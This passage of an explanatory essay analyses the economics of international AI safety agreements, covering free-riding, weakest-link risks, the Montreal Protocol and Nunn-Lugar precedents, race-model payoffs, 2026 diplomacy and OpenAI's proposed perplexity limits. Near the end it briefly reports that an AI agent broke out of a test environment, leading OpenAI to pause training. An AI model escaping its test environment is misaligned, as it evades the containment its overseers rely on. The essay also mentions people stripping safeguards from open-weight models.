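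Secrecy makes the American effort even harder to judge. The government finished its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but hadn't released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner called it a licensing system in all but name in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing their models with other governments. If the framework does prevent this, Britain's institute could lose early access to the models it was set up to test.

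## What unequal demand for safety implies for international agreements

People in rich and poor countries would pay different amounts for safer AI, but a government has to add up what protection is worth to all its citizens, so a large poor country may have more reason to pay than a small rich one. Some countries can afford safety but fear falling behind a rival. Offering them money does much less to bring them into an agreement than it does for countries that can't afford safety.

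### Who would pay for a shared cut in risk

A country's total willingness to pay is the amount per person multiplied by its population. Suppose an AI safety programme would lower everyone's risk of death by 1 in 10,000. With a value of a statistical life (VSL) of $10 million, each American would pay up to $1,000, or $340 billion across 340 million people. The table compares this with countries that have one-sixth of American income per person.

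| | Population | Income elasticity 0.5 | Income elasticity 1 | Income elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 340 million | $340 billion | $340 billion | $340 billion |
| Large poorer country | 1.4 billion | $572 billion | $233 billion | $95 billion |
| Small poorer country | 10 million | $4.1 billion | $1.7 billion | $0.7 billion |

The large poorer country has about China's population and relative income. At an elasticity of 1, it would pay about two-thirds as much as the United States, and at an elasticity below about 0.8, it would pay more. A country of 10 million people as rich as Americans would pay only $10 billion. India, with about 1/32 of American income per person, would still pay about $45 billion at an elasticity of 1.

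These sums are what the protection would be worth to each country, but governments may spend far less. Even Britain's AI testing body gets less than $100 million a year.

Countries also have a reason to let others pay for safety. Let *Q* be the amount of safety that all countries together have bought, in billions of dollars. Suppose the next dollar of safety is worth *a/Q* dollars to a country, where *a* is that country's total from the table at an elasticity of 1. The country buys more only while *a/Q* is above 1, so it stops when *Q* reaches *a*.

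The United States would buy $340 billion of safety. At that point, another dollar's worth would be worth 69 cents to the large poorer country and half a cent to the small one, so neither would add anything and the United States would pay the whole bill. The best amount for the three countries together is the sum of their values, $575 billion, so they would have only 59% of it.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, concluded that members of military alliances and other international organisations spend too little in total, and that the larger members pay more than their proportional share. In their figures for NATO in 1964, the United States spent 9.0% of its national income on defence, while Luxembourg spent 1.7% despite being one of the richest members per person.

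Turkey was the poorest NATO member per person but spent 5.8% of its GNP on defense, more than Canada's 4.4%. It had a border with the Soviet Union and a long-running dispute with Greece. Portugal spent 7.7%, which Zeckhauser later attributed to its colonies, since only Portugal benefited from controlling them. Countries spend more when part of the benefit goes to them alone.

*Economics of Alliances* (Shimizu, 2015), a survey of later research, describes the underlying idea as a claim about whichever member values the shared good most. For AI safety, that could be the United States or China, depending on the income elasticity and on how dangerous each government thinks AI is. If the United States refused to pay in the three-country example, the large poorer country would buy $233 billion of safety itself. Each large country might therefore put off paying in the hope that the other would pay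 first. Small countries have less to gain from holding out, because nobody expects them to pay for the whole programme.

### Whether the least careful developer sets the risk

So far, a dollar spent on safety has helped equally wherever a country spent it. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that many public goods don't work like this. If *x* is each country's contribution, the level of protection *X* could follow any of three rules:

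| Rule | Protection | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | *X* = the total of all *x* | Finding and reporting flaws in widely used software |
| Weakest link | *X* = the smallest *x* | Keeping a dangerous model from being stolen or released |
| Best shot | *X* = the largest *x* | Discovering a method of controlling AI that others can copy |

The usual example of a weakest link is an island whose residents each build part of a sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest part, however high the rest is. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* also gives the example of smallpox, which countries could eradicate only by stopping it everywhere.

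Rich countries had a strong reason to help poor ones eliminate smallpox. The campaign that ended the disease cost about $300 million between 1967 and 1979, and international donors paid about a third. The United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year to protect itself from smallpox, and it could stop that spending once the last case, in Somalia, was over.

Most AI risks are less clear-cut than a sea wall. Suppose nine careful developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and a tenth has a 5% chance. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of them does so is

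*1 − 0.999⁹ × 0.95 = 5.9%*

The total risk would fall to 5.0% if the nine careful developers became perfectly safe, but to 3.4% if the tenth only halved its own risk. A rich country that hosted the nine would do better to pay for safeguards at the tenth, even if they cost more per developer.

The payment can be less than the full cost of the safeguards. Suppose they cost $2 billion and are worth $1.5 billion to the country hosting the careless developer and $30 billion to the rich country. The rich country only needs to pay a little over $500 million to make the safeguards worthwhile for both. But the host country has an incentive to pretend they are worth nothing to it and hold out for the full $2 billion.

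Hirshleifer found that people tend to underprovide weakest-link goods, such as a sea wall, less than ordinary public goods, and best-shot goods, such as a discovery anyone can copy, more. A resident who skimps on the wall floods their own home, whereas someone who waits to copy a neighbour's discovery loses nothing. This suggests that countries may need an agreement most for safety research, even though a single rich country could do it alone. But his weakest-link result is less reassuring when incomes differ, because everyone's protection may then fall to what the poorest can afford.

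If the main danger is that the most capable systems will escape human control, only the few developers at the frontier matter. The 190 or so countries without such developers can do little to raise or lower the risk, so their demand for safety affects it mainly through diplomacy. But one careless developer at the frontier could be enough to cause a loss of control, so a rich country with two careful developers and one reckless one wouldn't be safe.

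Developers behind the frontier can also create danger by releasing their models openly. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone can download the model and try to remove its safeguards. The best open models are some months behind the frontier. Suppose the lag is six months, and a frontier developer finds in January that its newest model could help someone make a pandemic virus. Keeping that model private would give governments until about July to improve their defences, such as screening orders for dangerous DNA. After that, safety would depend on whether the least careful developer able to build an equivalent model released it.

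A six-month lag also limits how long a pause at the frontier can work. If only the leading companies stopped, the followers could catch up in about six months, although they might slow down without new work to copy. An agreement among rich countries could therefore be enough for a short pause. For a long pause, the countries just behind the frontier would also have to join, particularly China, whose developers make the best open models.

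### Three times rich countries paid for others' safety

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limited CFCs, the chemicals in fridges and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the treaty would cost Americans $21 billion and bring them $3.6 trillion of benefits by 2165, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. It estimated that the benefits would still be $1.4 trillion if only the United States cut its emissions. The other $2.2 trillion depended on cuts by other countries.

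Poorer countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to meet each deadline. In 1990, the treaty's members also agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which rich countries pay into. The fund covers the extra cost of switching to safer chemicals, so a factory that has to spend $5 million on new equipment that will save it $2 million can get $3 million. The first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined the treaty, which both did.

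Rich countries have since paid more than $4 billion into the Montreal Protocol's fund for poorer countries. They stopped nearly all production of CFCs by 1996, and poorer countries followed by 2010. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty, and countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals it originally covered. The ban on trading these chemicals with non-members also gave countries a reason to join, but China and India would have had much less reason to do so without the fund.

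The Nuclear Safety Account had less success. Governments set it up in 1993 at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development to pay for urgent improvements at old Soviet-built reactors. An accident at one of these could have spread radioactive material across Europe, as Chernobyl did in 1986. The donors didn't want to keep the reactors running forever, so in return they asked for promises to close them.

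Grants made old Soviet-built nuclear reactors safer, but European Union (EU) membership did more to get them closed. Bulgaria received about 24 million ECU (the euro's forerunner) for the four oldest reactors at Kozloduy and agreed to close them by about 1998 if it had enough electricity from other sources. It closed two at the end of 2002 and the other two on 31 December 2006, the day before it joined the EU. Lithuania also closed its Soviet-built reactors as a condition of membership. Russia, which had no prospect of membership, received about 75 million ECU. It improved its old reactors but later extended the lives of several of them.

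In 1991 two American senators, Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, persuaded Congress to help secure the weapons of the collapsing Soviet Union. Congress let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million at first, about $1.50 per American, and a similar amount in most later years. The money paid for work including guarded storage, secure railway wagons and cutting up missiles. By 2013, the programme had helped to deactivate more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroy more than 900 long-range missiles. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had given up all the nuclear weapons on their territory by the end of 1996.

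The United States was paying for its own protection, since many of these weapons had been aimed at it and others might have been stolen. The successor states could barely pay their soldiers. But the programme also depended on good relations. Russia ended most of the cooperation in 2014, after it seized Crimea and relations with the United States broke down, although by then it could afford to guard its weapons itself.

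In all three cases, donors paid for specific equipment or work that they could check. An AI fund could do the same by paying for secure data centres, safety tests in local languages, or screening at DNA laboratories. Such a fund would suit small, poor countries whose weak safeguards endanger others. China is a much weaker candidate because it can afford safety measures and its people would be willing to pay a great deal in total. If China holds back, rivalry is the more likely reason.

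The Montreal Protocol's later deadlines for poorer countries are also a bad model for limits on the most capable AI. CFC factories in those countries could keep running for years because each did only a little damage to the ozone layer. Some traders smuggled CFCs from those countries into rich ones. If a poor country had ten extra years to limit AI training, a foreign company could build its data centre there. Longer deadlines would be safer for rules on hospital software or hiring, where most of the harm stays within the country.

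### When payments backfire

Paying a country to reduce a danger can give it a reason to create more of it. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, factories in poorer countries could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas and a by-product of making a refrigerant. One economist estimated that the credits would be worth €4.7 billion, while destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Some factories seem to have made extra refrigerant so that they could destroy more HFC-23. The European Union stopped accepting the credits in 2013.

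A fund that paid the most careless AI developers to improve could also lead a company to delay an obvious safeguard in the hope that somebody else would pay for it. Donors could reduce this temptation by paying every developer that met a standard, although much of the money would then go to companies that would have met it anyway. They could also base payments on each developer's record from before the fund was announced.

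Aid can also free money for other uses. Critics of the Nunn-Lugar programme complained that if the United States paid to dismantle old Russian missiles, Russia could spend its own money on new ones. Congress had anticipated this and required the president to certify that countries receiving aid were investing substantially in dismantling weapons themselves and weren't modernising their forces beyond legitimate defence needs. Similarly, a free set of AI safety tests might save a company $50 million, which it could then spend on making its models more capable.

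How much this matters depends on what the company would have done without help. If it would have released the model untested, the free tests make the release safer without saving the company money. If it would have paid for the same tests itself, it can spend the money it saves on capability. The case for sharing is therefore strongest with developers that do very little testing, but those developers could also gain the most from being careless.

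Some safety tools also make AI more capable. A method that gets an AI system to follow instructions reliably also makes it a better weapon or product. Nuclear aid had a similar problem. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons were easier to share because they did little to make the weapons more powerful. American officials publicly described the idea in 1962, partly so that the Soviet Union would copy it. The nearest AI equivalents to these locks are probably protection against theft of model weights and tests for dangerous abilities. But a developer that wants those abilities can also use the tests to measure its progress.

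### What an insecure country needs besides money

Take again the government that values its own safe success with AI at 100, a feared rival's success at 30 and a disaster at zero. Releasing a system now carries a 10% risk of disaster, and testing it for a year lowers this to 2%. Suppose both countries face the same choice. If they choose the same thing, each is equally likely to finish first, and only the first system matters. The government's expected values are:

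| | Rival tests | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests | 63.7 | 27 |
| Government releases now | 90 | 58.5 |

Both countries would be better off if both tested (a payoff of 63.7) than if both raced (58.5), but each does better by releasing now, whatever the other does. Persuading the government to test with money alone would take a payment of 26 to 32 units, about a quarter to a third of what winning is worth. No safety fund could afford that if the prize were control of the most powerful technology in the world. The payer would also have to verify that the country was testing.

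With good verification, the payment may be unnecessary. Suppose the rival catches a cheat with probability *q*, early enough to release its own system at the same time. Cheating is then worth

*90(1 − q) + 58.5q*

The government does better by keeping the agreement if this is less than 63.7, which requires *q* above about 84%. If it becomes less afraid of the rival and values the rival's success at 60, keeping the agreement is worth 78.4 and mutual racing is worth 72. Inspectors then need to catch only about 64% of cheats. So promises that make defeat less frightening can partly make up for weak inspections.

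In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their medium-range land-based missiles and let each other inspect their bases and factories. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, even though the Soviet Union was much poorer and each side still considered the other a threat. The 1972 ban on biological weapons had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it.

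Compliance with some international agreements can be checked without sending inspectors into a country. Scientists measuring the air found that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had risen after 2012, and they traced a large part of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the scientists published their findings and the Chinese authorities acted. AI training can't be measured this way. Large data centres are hard to hide, but outsiders can't see whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

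Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company divides its computing power, how much of its AI research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents. Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company to verify safety practices and report incidents. However, Chinese officials would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by an American company, and an international agreement would need inspectors acceptable to both sides. A country might also refuse inspections for fear of revealing its best methods.

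Assurances work only if countries believe them. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the roughly 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads on its territory. The Nunn-Lugar programme helped to pay for this, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia seized Crimea 20 years later and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. A government asked to give up an advantage in AI in return for a promise will probably remember this and may insist on something harder to withdraw. For example, the leading country could give others continuing access to its best AI and store spare copies on their territory, although those copies would be easier to steal.

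### AI agreements and proposals in 2026

At the start of December 2026, no agreement in force limited the capabilities of the AI that countries or companies could build. Governments had mostly agreed to share evidence and talk.

The United Nations set up a scientific panel of 40 independent experts to give every government the same assessment of AI. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel noted in its July 2026 preliminary report that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear. A shared report costs poor countries nothing and could reduce disagreement over how dangerous AI is. Beliefs about that danger affect willingness to pay for safety as much as income does.

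The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva a few days later. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), participants wanted to narrow the digital divide between countries and protect people's rights. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said billions of people still had no access to AI. These concerns suggest a possible bargain in which poorer countries accept safety rules in return for access to AI, much as many countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for help with peaceful nuclear power.

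In November 2024, a smaller group of governments linked their national testing bodies in a network. The founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. They have tested models together, including in Kiswahili and Telugu, languages in which a model's safeguards may be weaker than in English. Sharing tests helps a country like Kenya, which would find it hard to build them alone. But China wasn't a founding member, so the network can do little about the most important rivalry, between China and the United States.

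At a summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that the United States and China would hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". In November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides also expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted them to avoid misunderstandings while they continued to compete.

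A warning channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack without requiring either side to slow down, which is probably why the United States and China could agree on it. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

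This is the reverse of what the simple argument predicts, since the president of the richer country was more reluctant. Xi's statement committed China to nothing, so it doesn't show that China would accept strict limits. China also has a competitive reason to favour restraint, because its best models are behind America's. A better test would be whether either government let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

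Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to agree common safeguards. According to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*, the proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for people to be able to intervene in advanced AI systems, developers to report incidents, and independent safety checks. The G20 includes the countries with the largest total willingness to pay, including China, India, Indonesia and Brazil, and leaves out most of the small countries that would pay little, so it is a sensible place to divide the cost. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) points out that Britain needs the United States and China to take part.

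Britain is also waiting for other countries. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law. Waiting avoids putting British companies at a disadvantage, but if every country waited, none would regulate first.

### Limits that AI companies have proposed

Companies have gone further than governments in proposing limits. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for AI developers to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI says that when an AI agent broke out of a test environment in September,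 the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models, "at a real competitive cost". It wants common rules so that careful companies don't fall behind.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman acknowledge that countries increasingly see the most capable AI as vital to their security. Their proposal doesn't name a first limit, an inspector or a penalty for breaking the rules, so it would do little to reassure a government that expected its rival to cheat.

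OpenAI suggests perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how badly a model predicts text, which is split into pieces called tokens. Log-perplexity is the average of *−ln p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives each correct next token, so a lower number is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects major new abilities somewhere between 0.68 and 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

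Davidmanheim also points out that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's do, which makes their scores look better. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total *−ln p* of 1.4. The model that splits the word into two tokens scores 0.70 per token, while the one that splits it into three scores 0.47. Companies could avoid this problem by measuring per character on the same text.

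A harder problem is that perplexity measures only the results of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for doing tasks well. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining scores. On a general index of capability, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o scored 127.

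Anthropic's chief science officer shared his company's figures four days after OpenAI's announcement and offered to collaborate. But Kaplan (2026) warned in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a limit on this measure would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among openly released reasoning models, capability at a given level of perplexity has risen 52% as fast as it has for the best open models overall (interval 35% to 75%). This suggests that the limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies to the leading private models, and companies facing a real limit would try harder to get round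 it.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still think limiting perplexity would be better than nothing. They would combine the limit with other measures because a company could cheat, for instance by training a very capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly.

A shared limit has an advantage over a shared safety budget because it reduces each company's fear that others will use the delay to get ahead. But a limit that only OpenAI and Anthropic accepted would leave out Google and every Chinese developer. In the race models, a company that slows down alone improves safety much less than a common limit would, and two companies slowing down together would have part of the same problem.

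### Growing first or agreeing early

The advice to "grow first, then clean up" has some merit for AI. A poor country may save more lives by spending on clinics than on AI testing, and cheaper AI could help it get richer. Governments will also know more about AI's dangers in five years than they do now. If they agree too early, they could spend years enforcing a limit that turns out to have little to do with safety.

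But waiting for poorer countries to catch up would take decades. If a country with one-sixth of American income grew at 5% a year while the United States grew at 2%, the two would be equally rich after about 62 years. Even doubling the poorer country's income would take 14 years, and at an elasticity of 1 this would only double what each person would pay for safety.

AI is changing much faster than that. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Crossing Pachocki's window would have taken a model 11 months at the old rate and would take about seven weeks at the new one. The acceleration might not last, and the figures come from one company, but negotiators can't safely assume they have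 14 years. Xinhua reported in *联合国报告呼吁尽快完善人工智能治理* (2026) that Guterres advised countries to act quickly rather than wait and see.

Another reason to agree early is that countries may find it easier before they know who will win. In the basic race model, competitors choose the most safety when none of them knows its own strength. A government that might lose has reason to want the winner to accept limits and share the benefits. Once it is sure of winning, it has less to gain from either. This argument may already apply less to the United States because it is confident of its lead, although Chinese developers are only some months behind.

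Whether waiting makes sense also depends on the measure. Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would lose little at first from a limit on the most capable models, though it could later delay medicines and other benefits that they need more than rich countries do. Waiting for these countries' incomes to rise before limiting what a handful of companies in the United States and China can build would bring no benefit. Waiting may make more sense for rules on ordinary uses of AI, which need inspectors and courts that a poor country may not yet be able to pay for.

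An early agreement can be changed later. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Three years later its members changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. They could do this quickly because the treaty let them tighten existing limits by a vote, without every country ratifying the change. An AI agreement would need to be at least as easy to change, since the first thing it limited might soon matter less than something it left out.
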